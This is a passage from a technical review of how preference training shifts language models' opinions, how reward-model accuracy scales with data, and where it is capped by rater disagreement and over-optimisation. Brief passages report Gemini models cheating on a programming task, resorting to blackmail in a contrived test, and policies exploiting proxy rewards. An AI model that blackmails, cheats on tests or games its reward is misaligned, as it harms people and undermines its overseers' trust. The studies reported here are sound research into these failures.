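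However, the measure does not show which side each gap favours. If supportive answers win half of the pairs and opposing answers win the other half, the dataset would favour neither side even if every gap were wide. But many small gaps that all favour the same side could add up over 61,000 pairs. A small average gap therefore makes a large drift less likely but does not rule it out.

### When the two answers take opposite sides

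To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with wide gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. In one version, the supportive answer was always the chosen one, and in the other the labels were reversed. They fixed the labels in advance, so no person or AI judge compared the answers.

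The table gives results for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat. The UltraFeedback rows show the change in support and appear to come from the same model.

| Topic | Preference data | Stance measured | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | UltraFeedback | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Supportive answers chosen | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Opposing answers chosen | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
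| Immigration | UltraFeedback | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Supportive answers chosen | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Opposing answers chosen | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | UltraFeedback | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action | Supportive answers chosen | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Opposing answers chosen | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

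With DPO and the wide gap, the same model that had barely changed its support for abortion after training on UltraFeedback became strongly supportive or strongly opposed, depending on the labels. PPO barely changed the model's stance in either direction. SimPO shifted it modestly towards support and hardly at all towards opposition.

The results for PPO and SimPO do not fit the value-gap explanation well. On immigration and climate change, both methods raised support at least as much with ordinary UltraFeedback pairs as with pairs designed to teach support. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, which may account for some of this. Still, only the DPO results show clearly that preference training needed a value gap between the paired responses to shift the model's stance.

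Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already favours but moves the model "only partway" towards one it doesn't. Part of their evidence is a misprint. Their text gives 0.46 as the change in support for immigration when the chosen answers opposed it, but their appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06, so the model had moved a long way towards the labels.

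On abortion, the probability of opposition rose by 0.90, so it ended at 0.90 or higher, which is also more than "partway". Averaged over all 11 topics, DPO moved this Llama model by 0.49 towards opposition and 0.42 towards support. The smaller Qwen model does show the pattern that the researchers describe, with average shifts of 0.23 towards opposition and 0.44 towards support.

### Why the methods gave different results

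Bhatia and colleagues attribute DPO's uneven effect to its gradient, which they describe as strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen answer a high probability. But the DPO loss gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, whatever probability the reference model gives to its answers.

The starting probability matters because preference training multiplies odds. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by 20, a stance that starts at 40% rises to 93%, but one that starts at 3% rises only to 38%, so the model still expresses it less than half the time.

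Bhatia and colleagues also appear to reverse the role of β in DPO. They state that smaller values keep the policy closer to the reference model, whereas in the standard theory smaller values let it move further. They describe β in the standard way for PPO, which pursues the same objective. They report that a test of several values supported their statement about DPO. A short run could produce that result because β also scales DPO's gradient, but the policy would then have stayed closer because training was unfinished, not because the pull towards the reference model was stronger.

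The proposed explanation for PPO's failure to shift the WildChat models is the KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. Yet PPO changed opinions substantially in models that began with SFT on Alpaca. When opposing answers were chosen, opposition rose by 0.16 to 0.54 depending on the topic, with an average of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for DPO. These figures are uncertain because the appendix prints exactly the same drift magnitudes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set must be a mistake. If either set is correct, PPO's failure to shift the WildChat models isn't a general property of the method.

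Changing SimPO's target margin made little difference to the drift. This counts against the explanation that SimPO stops early because its training signal fades once the chosen answer leads by that margin, since a larger margin should then have produced a larger drift. The appendix also casts doubt on whether SimPO stops early at all. It shows support for immigration peaking only at the end of training, with a drift time of 1.00, although the main text gives 0.34.

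Another possible explanation is the difference in learning rates. DPO's was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, and with common optimisers the learning rate largely determines how far each step moves the model. The researchers followed published recommendations for each method, which is reasonable for reproducing normal practice, but it means the experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of its settings. Settings made a large difference in Mahadik and colleagues' DPO runs.

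So the experiment shows that preference training can reverse a model's stance when the data consistently favour one side, but not which method does so most readily. It also provides little evidence about human judgements of opposing views. Community Alignment would be a good dataset for testing these, because its answers differ in the values they mention and its labels come from people.

### When the data contain a majority and a minority view

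Real training data rarely take one side every time. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between two sides. They used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

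Half of the questions, which the researchers call "covered", went into the training data, each in 25 paraphrases. The other half never appeared in training, so they show whether a learned opinion carries over to new questions.

The training data came in 11 mixtures, with one group's share of the opinions rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The mixture determined how often each group's answer was used as the example in SFT, chosen over the other group's in DPO, and rewarded in GRPO. The opinions came from people, but nobody had compared two answers written by a model.

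Liu and colleagues trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their five training sequences were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Any stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so only the final stage pushed the model towards one group.

For each trained model, they counted how many of its answers matched the first group's most common answer (n₁) and how many matched the second group's (n₂). The agreement score is:

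A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means the model agrees equally often with both groups. The amplification score is A − p when p, the first group's share of the training data, is above 0.5, and p − A when p is below 0.5. A positive score means the model leans further towards the majority group than its training data does.

After SFT on data in which 60% of the answers were Democratic, the Llama model's agreement score on covered questions was 0.72, meaning that about 72% of its answers that matched either party matched the Democrats. Its amplification score was therefore 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic answers in the data, the agreement score was 0.26, which gives an amplification score of 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14 in the Republican direction.

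The table gives each sequence's amplification score, averaged over the three models and three comparisons. It leaves out the balanced mixture and the two mixtures with only one group's opinions.

| Training sequence | Covered questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +0.04 | −0.10 |
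| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +0.13 | −0.09 |

On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the majority view in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and sequence. On new questions, they still leaned towards the majority in their training data, but usually less than the data did. Their lean grew as the mixture moved from 30% to 70%, then flattened. This plateau appeared as the data became more one-sided, so it doesn't show what would happen with more data.

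### How much of this is exaggeration?

Liu and colleagues recorded the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, which explains part of the result. A model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly would give the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question, so it would choose that answer every time and score 1.0. If the labels were spread at random over the paraphrases, the Democratic answer would be the more common one for about 85% of the questions. A model that learned the more common answer to each question would score about 0.85, higher than the 0.72 that SFT produced.

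The researchers anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification was smaller, especially after SFT, but it persisted. Their alternative score has a similar weakness, though, because it compares the model with each group's actual spread of answers, and the two groups often differ only slightly. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other choose an answer, a model that gives it a 60% probability gets the maximum score for agreeing with the first group. The model would appear to exaggerate the training mixture even if that mixture was 60–40 and the model had reproduced it exactly.

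There is better reason to expect real exaggeration from DPO, which could turn a small majority among the labellers into near-certainty in the model. Under perfect training, a 60–40 split in the labels multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 1.5 to the power 1/β. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the multiplier about 58 and takes an answer from 50% to 98%. Not all of their models trained long enough to become that lopsided, but those trained with DPO were much more confident than those trained with SFT alone, even when the mixture was balanced.

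GRPO exaggerated less, though not necessarily because it represented the mixture more faithfully. It learns from differences in reward among eight answers to the same prompt, so eight identical answers provide no training signal. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO had already made the models too confident to produce the varied answers that a later GRPO stage needs. This would explain the low amplification when GRPO followed DPO, where the Llama model trained on 80% Democratic answers had an agreement score of only 0.74.

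Reasoning before answering made a larger difference. In another version of the experiment, the training examples included short passages of reasoning GPT-5.4 had written to support the assigned answers, and the models wrote their own reasoning before choosing an option. Agreement on covered questions then followed the mixture closely. The models still learned to favour the majority, so developers can't rely on reasoning to make a model neutral.

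Amplification also occurred with different random seeds, in models that had already been trained to follow instructions, and after SFT on data with five times as many general knowledge questions as opinion questions.

When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the models' lean usually reversed too, so that a model trained mostly on Democratic answers tended to give Republican ones. The models must have partly learned which option number to choose. That habit has no political content, but it could carry over to new questions and look like a political opinion. For example, in the covered questions on religion, the evangelical answer had the higher number 67% of the time, so a general preference for high numbers would look like agreement with evangelicals. Bhatia and colleagues avoided this problem by having models write free answers, and their results are better evidence that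 training changes what a model would tell a user.

### Does the same pattern hold in production models?

Small open models trained for a few hours may not behave like commercial ones. In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team gave the pretrained models the usual Gemini SFT, with none of the later stages, and compared the results with the released versions.

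The results were "remarkably similar" across tests of safety and alignment. The tests measured how often the models made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma, answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones or cheated on a programming task. The team also compared the models' behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. It had expected reinforcement learning to play a larger role, and now plans to focus some of its safety work on SFT.

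The researchers warn against applying the finding to other families of models, and note that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also expect many of the behaviours that their AI raters flagged in the user prompts to be false alarms. The tests did not cover political or moral opinions. The later stages may still have affected safety despite the similar scores, since some of their effects could have cancelled out.

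Human preferences may still have had a significant influence on these models. SFT examples often come from an earlier model, which may have gone through preference training. By imitating those examples, the new model can learn from the human judgements used to train the earlier one.

A follow-up by Google DeepMind shows that the source of the examples matters a great deal. The team studied two odd behaviours in Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. They trained the base model on answers to 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo 3 project. Both behaviours appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely disappeared when other companies' models had answered the same prompts.

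Deleting the examples responsible for an unwanted behaviour often fails to remove it. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the other models' answers removed the confusion about dates, whereas deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. After deletion, the model apparently generalised from related behaviour elsewhere in the data, while a replacement answer gives it an example of what to do instead.

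The team isn't sure why this happens. A third behaviour, Gemini's tendency to express distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, was unlike the others in that it depended more on the choice of prompts than on which model wrote the answers. If opinions behave like the confusion about dates, a developer who deletes every partisan example may still end up with a partisan model, and would do better to supply examples of the stance the model should take.

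### Traits that nobody judged

A model can also pick up a leaning from data in which nobody has expressed or judged it. Liu and colleagues had their opinionated Llama models answer 5,000 questions about maths, common sense or general knowledge, then trained smaller models to imitate the answers. These students shifted slightly towards their teachers' opinions. Pairs of teachers differed by an average of 63 points in agreement on covered questions, while their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that scores alone can have a similar effect. In its experiments, a small student model wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. Compared with a copy trained under a judge that preferred a different animal, the student shifted towards its own judge's favourite in 17 of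 48 set-ups. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by several per cent, and the animals that the student named changed in only two set-ups. Removing the part of the reward on which the two judges differed eliminated the effect in both set-ups where the researchers tried it. They detected no transfer in any individual set-up when the judge was built on a different model from the student. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, opinions did transfer between model families, so the two effects may have different causes. When Kim and Choi gave the judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers instead of an animal, the student had shifted by the end of training in six of 12 set-ups, but in two of those six it moved away from the judge's preference.

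## Does more preference data keep improving predictions of human judgement?

Preference training with a reward model can transfer only the judgements that the reward model has learned to predict. The obvious way to improve its predictions is to collect more comparisons. In 2022, this seemed to produce slow but dependable improvement.

### One percentage point per doubling

Bai and colleagues trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on their crowdworkers' choices. For the helpfulness data, they fitted a formula to the models' accuracy on held-out pairs:

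accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The logarithm is almost certainly natural, since the paper elsewhere gives log(64) as about 4.2. Doubling the data therefore adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about one percentage point, and doubling the size of the model adds half a point. With base-10 logarithms, doubling the data would add less than half a point. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites a similar estimate of 1.1% per doubling, up to 65,000 examples, from an earlier project on summaries.

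Returns diminish because each extra percentage point takes twice as much data as the one before. By this formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 million comparisons to reach 80% accuracy. It would reach 100% at about 10 trillion, which is impossible if people disagree, so accuracy must eventually rise more slowly than the formula predicts.

Bai and colleagues trained their models on each comparison only once, so they drew their curve by testing models partway through a run rather than by training separate models on datasets of different sizes. The formula failed on a dataset of comparisons between summaries, where accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion. They suspect this is because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

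Accuracy also fell when both answers in a pair had high scores, partly because good answers are harder to tell apart. As developers collect comparisons from better models, the preferences become harder to predict.

### When a larger dataset is no better

Shen and colleagues compared four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of different sizes. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, more data usually helped, though the larger models gained less from each doubling. Gains were largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling.

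On RewardBench, a broader test of chat, reasoning and safety, adding data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The source dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety at every sample size. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) held dataset size constant by training reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested them all on the same UltraFeedback prompts. How well the training comparisons connected to the test answers helped explain which models were accurate. The test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model rather than with people.

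Shen and colleagues also reversed some of the training labels at random. Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion that reward models are "extremely noise invariant" and tolerate 30% to 40% reversed labels with little loss. With 30% reversed, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 78.9% of its best accuracy on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy was 70%, it fell to 55%, losing three quarters of its advantage over guessing. On UltraFeedback and the Arena votes, models kept 92% to 95%. Random errors do less damage than one might expect because they make a reward model less confident without changing which answer it should favour. More data can therefore compensate for them, but not for errors that all favour the same kind of answer.

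### Fifteen million votes from a forum

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, went far beyond these dataset sizes by using votes that people had already cast. They built 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. People also wrote the answers, so the comparisons weren't between outputs of a language model. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked their loss on three kinds of test:

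| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Rejecting a well-written answer that is wrong or off-topic | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective | Choosing the correct answer to a maths or coding problem | No improvement at 1.5 billion parameters, mixed results at 7 billion, steady improvement at 72 billion |
| Subjective | Predicting which chatbot answer people or GPT-4 preferred | Loss soon levelled off or rose, and 72 billion parameters did no better than 7 billion |

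Bai and colleagues' trend therefore continued for mistakes and deception, but apparently not for matters of taste. Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding an improvement. A model that stops favouring length will look worse on a test whose labels favour longer answers. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length and were right on 82% of held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. With more data, accuracy rose on the pairs won by the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others.

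One such test, *Style over Substance* (2026), audited human preferences between descriptions of emotions and found almost no signal left in the labels after removing style.

To test whether style bias explained this, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression that attributed as much of each choice as possible to length, lists, headings and bold text. The 72-billion-parameter model then did better than the 7-billion one on the human labels. More training data still didn't help, which the researchers call "an open question". The curve was also flat on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed guidelines and controlling for style changed little. Style bias can explain why the larger model seemed no better, but not why more data didn't help.

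Noisy test labels don't explain the plateau well either. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, an improvement in true accuracy from 70% to 80% will show up as one from 62% to 68%, which is smaller but still visible.

Some of the rise could come from measuring loss instead of accuracy. Suppose 70% of people prefer an answer. A reward model that gives it a 70% chance has an average loss of 0.61. If more training raises that chance to 90%, the loss rises to 0.76, which is worse than guessing, though the model still picks the same answer. But the regression also rescaled the models' scores to fit the test labels, which should correct most overconfidence, and the trend stayed flat.

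The best explanation is that forum votes and the chatbot tests measure different things. Results after fine-tuning support this explanation. The team trained reward models on three preference datasets, starting either from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model or from one already trained on the forum data. The table gives their accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes, after controlling for style.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 7B with forum training | 72B | 72B with forum training |
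|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

So Arena votes were more predictable than the flat curve suggested, and the forum data helped once the models had seen some chatbot comparisons, though the gains were only 0.6 to 1.9 points for 15 million extra pairs. The largest dataset also gave the best results, but it differs from the others in more than size. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, gave hardly better results than a human-labelled dataset a fourteenth as large.

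Smooth improvement on a training task is weak evidence that a model is getting better at predicting human judgement. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), loss fell predictably as model size and compute grew, but the task was to tell which policy had written an answer, and it used no human labels.

### Which extra pairs help?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and filtered them. People checked a small share of the labels, and AI judges then labelled more pairs using similar human-checked examples as a guide. For the rest, the team kept pairs whose labels agreed with its reward models and sent many of the others to the AI judges. In total, the team kept about 26 million pairs.

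In a test on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the small dataset the team had started with, but adding curated pairs kept raising the average score across several benchmarks. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Scores rose further when the team also trained on pairs that had failed its checks, with their labels reversed.

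In the first round of curation, AI judges working alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Human checking helped most when annotators had guidance and research tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. With notes on what a good answer to that prompt would need, they raised it to 72.1, and with search engines and AI assistants as well, to 74.2. Most of the benchmarks in this average reward correctness, safety or not being swayed by style, so much of the gain came from people finding out which answer was right rather than from their opinions.

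Predictions of people's choices improved too. The next table compares accuracy on one set of Chatbot Arena votes. The number of pairs for InternLM2 is the figure *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Reward model | Training data | Accuracy on Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 20B | Over 2.4 million pairs, human and AI labels | 61.0% |
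| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Llama 8B | 80,000 pairs | 62.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 26 million curated pairs | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 26 million curated pairs | 77.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | The same, plus reversed rejects | 79.8% |

The first two rows show that the number of pairs means little by itself. The next two are harder to interpret because two models of similar size, trained on the same data, scored nearly seven points apart. Public training data can also overlap with public tests. The 80,000-pair dataset had 4,957 pairs that shared prompts with RewardBench and had to be removed.

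A reward model this accurate can still fail on a new kind of question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama version on 291 pairs in which people had a clear preference about how an assistant used its memories of them. It predicted 52.9% of their choices, while always picking the answer that ignored the memories would have predicted 55.0%. The reward model chose the answer that used the memories 81% of the time, while people chose it 45% of the time. Apparently, training on 26 million comparisons had not taught the model when people would rather the assistant didn't use its memories of them.

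The most direct successor from 2026, *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues), used no preference pairs. It trained on users' replies to a chatbot's answers, such as complaints about mistakes. An AI model sorted these replies by how satisfied the user seemed, which produced 186,000 examples. Most replies were not useful because they expressed no view. In a sample of 10,000, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The 8-billion-parameter version predicted 62.5% of the Arena votes, about as well as Skywork's model trained on 80,000 pairs.

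Accuracy on RM-Bench rose with both the amount of this feedback and the number of people who gave it. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, the one with ten times as many users always produced the better reward model. Ten thousand judgements from a thousand people may therefore produce a better reward model than ten thousand from a hundred people.

Correcting a few labels could change whether a reward model favoured refusal or compliance. The team had corrected 572 cases, about three in every thousand examples, in which a user complained about a justified refusal. Without those corrections, the smaller model's accuracy on requests it should refuse fell from 90% to 29%, while its accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72% to 97%.

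Old comparisons may also lose value as tastes change. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) trained models on earlier years, tested them on later ones, and scored them by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A model trained on press releases up to 2021 scored 0.066 lower on those from 2022 and 2023 than one trained on all years. The drop was 0.042 for jokes but only 0.007 for BBC articles. Part of each drop came from having less training data.

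### How much accuracy does disagreement allow?

A reward model can't always predict one person's choice when people choose differently, however good the data. The rate at which raters agree gives a rough limit on its accuracy.

Suppose that on every pair, a share q of raters prefers the more popular answer. Two raters picked at random agree if both choose that answer or both choose the other one:

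agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Shen and colleagues cite a figure of 73% agreement for general instructions, from the InstructGPT project. Setting the formula equal to 0.73 and solving for q gives:

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.84

The best possible predictor always picks the more popular answer, which matches a single rater's label 84% of the time. A second rater would match that label less often, because the second rater sometimes prefers the less popular answer.

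This assumes that every pair is equally contested. If pairs differ, q for each pair can be written as ½ + d, where d is the popular answer's lead over an even split. Agreement on that pair is ½ + 2d², and the best possible accuracy is ½ + d. Agreement averages 73%, so d² averages 0.115, but the average of d depends on how much d varies between pairs. It is highest when d is the same for every pair, so the best possible average accuracy is at most 84% for any mix of pairs.

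At the other extreme, raters might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the remaining 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5), but no predictor could be right more than half the time on the split pairs, so the limit would also be 73%. The true limit therefore lies between 73% and 84%. For summaries, where Shen and colleagues cite agreement of 76%, it lies between 76% and 86%.

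Real pairs differ in how much annotators disagree about them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong preferences among some annotators in HelpSteer3 predicted which response another annotator would prefer, and the results supported treating preference strength as informative. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained a reward model using agreement between raters as a sign of how strong each preference was, and matched the final RewardBench 2 score of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

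The limit also depends on what counts as the right answer. If 84% of raters favour the popular answer on each pair, the limit is 84% when the test label is one rater's choice and 93% when it is the majority choice of three. The limit also rises if raters disagree because of lasting differences in taste and the predictor is given each rater's identity.

Published accuracy figures allow only a rough comparison with these limits. Bai and colleagues' formula gives an accuracy of about 72%, and their researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of a sample of pairs. If two crowdworkers also agreed only 63% of the time, no predictor could exceed 75% accuracy, and the reward models would have been close to that limit. But the researchers and crowdworkers may have had different standards, so crowdworkers probably agreed with each other more often than that.

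The calculation also works in reverse, from a model's accuracy to voter agreement. The best Skywork reward model predicted 79.8% of Arena votes, which implies that two voters would agree on those pairs at least 68% of the time, provided that the test hadn't leaked into the model's training data.

Selecting clear-cut pairs raises accuracy without any increase in data. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a judge on just 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, chosen partly for their wide margins in votes. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. (Their main finding is that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy.)

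A low score doesn't show that predictions have reached a limit, either. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested how well reward models predict preferences between pieces of writing after removing objective differences in quality. Standard reward models scored 52.7%, and those with 27 billion parameters did worse than those with 7 billion. Reward models that reasoned in words before choosing scored 81.8%, so most of these preferences were predictable, although standard reward models hadn't learned to predict them.

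A ceiling on prediction accuracy is easy to miscalculate when only a few people judge each item. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers judged each pair of AI-generated designs, puts the accuracy of a single designer at 74.1% and treats any model above 78% as suspect. It calculates the first figure by dividing the larger number of votes by five, so each designer is compared with a majority that can include their own vote. Five designers choosing at random would score 69% by this method. The 78% threshold assumes that nobody can beat chance on pairs that split three to two, but the design that wins such a split is more likely than not the one most designers would prefer. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids counting votes twice by estimating the ceiling from half of the raters and testing it on the other half.

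### A wall at 66%?

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* claims to have found a ceiling in practice. In this project, people talk to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice, then say which was better overall and on four specific qualities. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how Prolific balanced an earlier round of 23,404 British and American participants across 22 demographic groups. By June 2026, the project had about 50,000 votes with a clear winner.

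Prolific tried to predict these winners from measurements such as length, hedging and flattery, and from an AI model's ratings of quality. Accuracy stopped at about 66%. Asking an AI judge to read both conversations and choose the winner changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the judge also saw the person's past reasoning. Predictions from text embeddings were 59% accurate.

Prolific supports this ceiling with a second number, though the two have no reason to match. A factor analysis found that one underlying factor explained 65% of the variance in people's five ratings, and the report says the match with 66% is "probably not a coincidence". But the 65% measures how closely a person's five ratings move together, while the 66% measures how often a model can name the winner. If people picked a favourite by tossing a coin and gave it top marks for everything, one factor would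 explain all of the variance, but nobody could predict the winner more than half the time. A predictor could also be right every time when one factor explained only 20% of the variance, which would happen if the five ratings were unrelated but each followed an obvious rule.

The attempts to beat 66% also don't rule out a better predictor, because none of those that Prolific lists is a reward model trained on the full conversations. In Movva and colleagues' study of preference datasets, predictions from describable features improved on guessing by only two thirds as much as a reward model did, on average. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* likewise found that a model trained on the full text predicted people's choices better than one limited to criteria that can be put into words, and that noisy labels didn't explain the gap.

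Prolific also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells access to human raters and a ceiling on prediction gives customers a reason to keep paying for them. But it acknowledges that the missing 34% may be real signal that its methods can't extract. To test this, it plans to show the same people the same comparisons twice. There will be little left to predict if they often contradict themselves, but if they mostly repeat their choices, a better predictor is possible, though it may need more information about the person choosing.

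## Do the gains in behaviour level off or reverse?

A reward model that predicts most human choices can still lead to over-optimisation. To find when its mistakes start to outweigh the improvement in the policy, researchers need to measure the true quality of the policy's answers at every stage, and asking people each time would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) with a method that several later studies copied.

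The researchers replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. They treated this model's score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

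The researchers trained some policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. For others they used best-of-n selection, which involves no training. The policy generates n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. Selection also moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers.

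With either method, gold reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the change in gold reward:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The larger b is, the sooner the proxy's mistakes outweigh the gains. In the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting level only at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

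Larger proxies and more labels led to higher gold reward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than guessing. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to gold reward, whereas using four times as much data helped substantially.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose a proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the two vary equally. Answers that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will then average 1 point above the mean in gold reward, because noise accounts for half of their lead. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. For gold reward to fall, the proxy must be wrong in a consistent direction, and Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly with answers unlike those in its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the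 training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

The gold model is only an estimate of what people want. The experiment can't detect mistakes that the gold model and the proxies share, or cases where labellers choose something they didn't mean to.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on people's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in implied reward. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the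 dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the constraint on divergence was loose, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was the least prone to this decline. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but didn't prevent the fall.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula. The results therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't establish which equation describes the curve.

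In DPO, the fall is possible because a finite set of preference pairs leaves out the vast majority of possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where one judge prefers the first to the second and another prefers the reverse. The loss is lowest when the policy gives those two answers equal probability, which it can do by writing each of them half the time or by almost always writing the third answer, which nobody has judged.

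### How much improvement can a dataset support?

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to:

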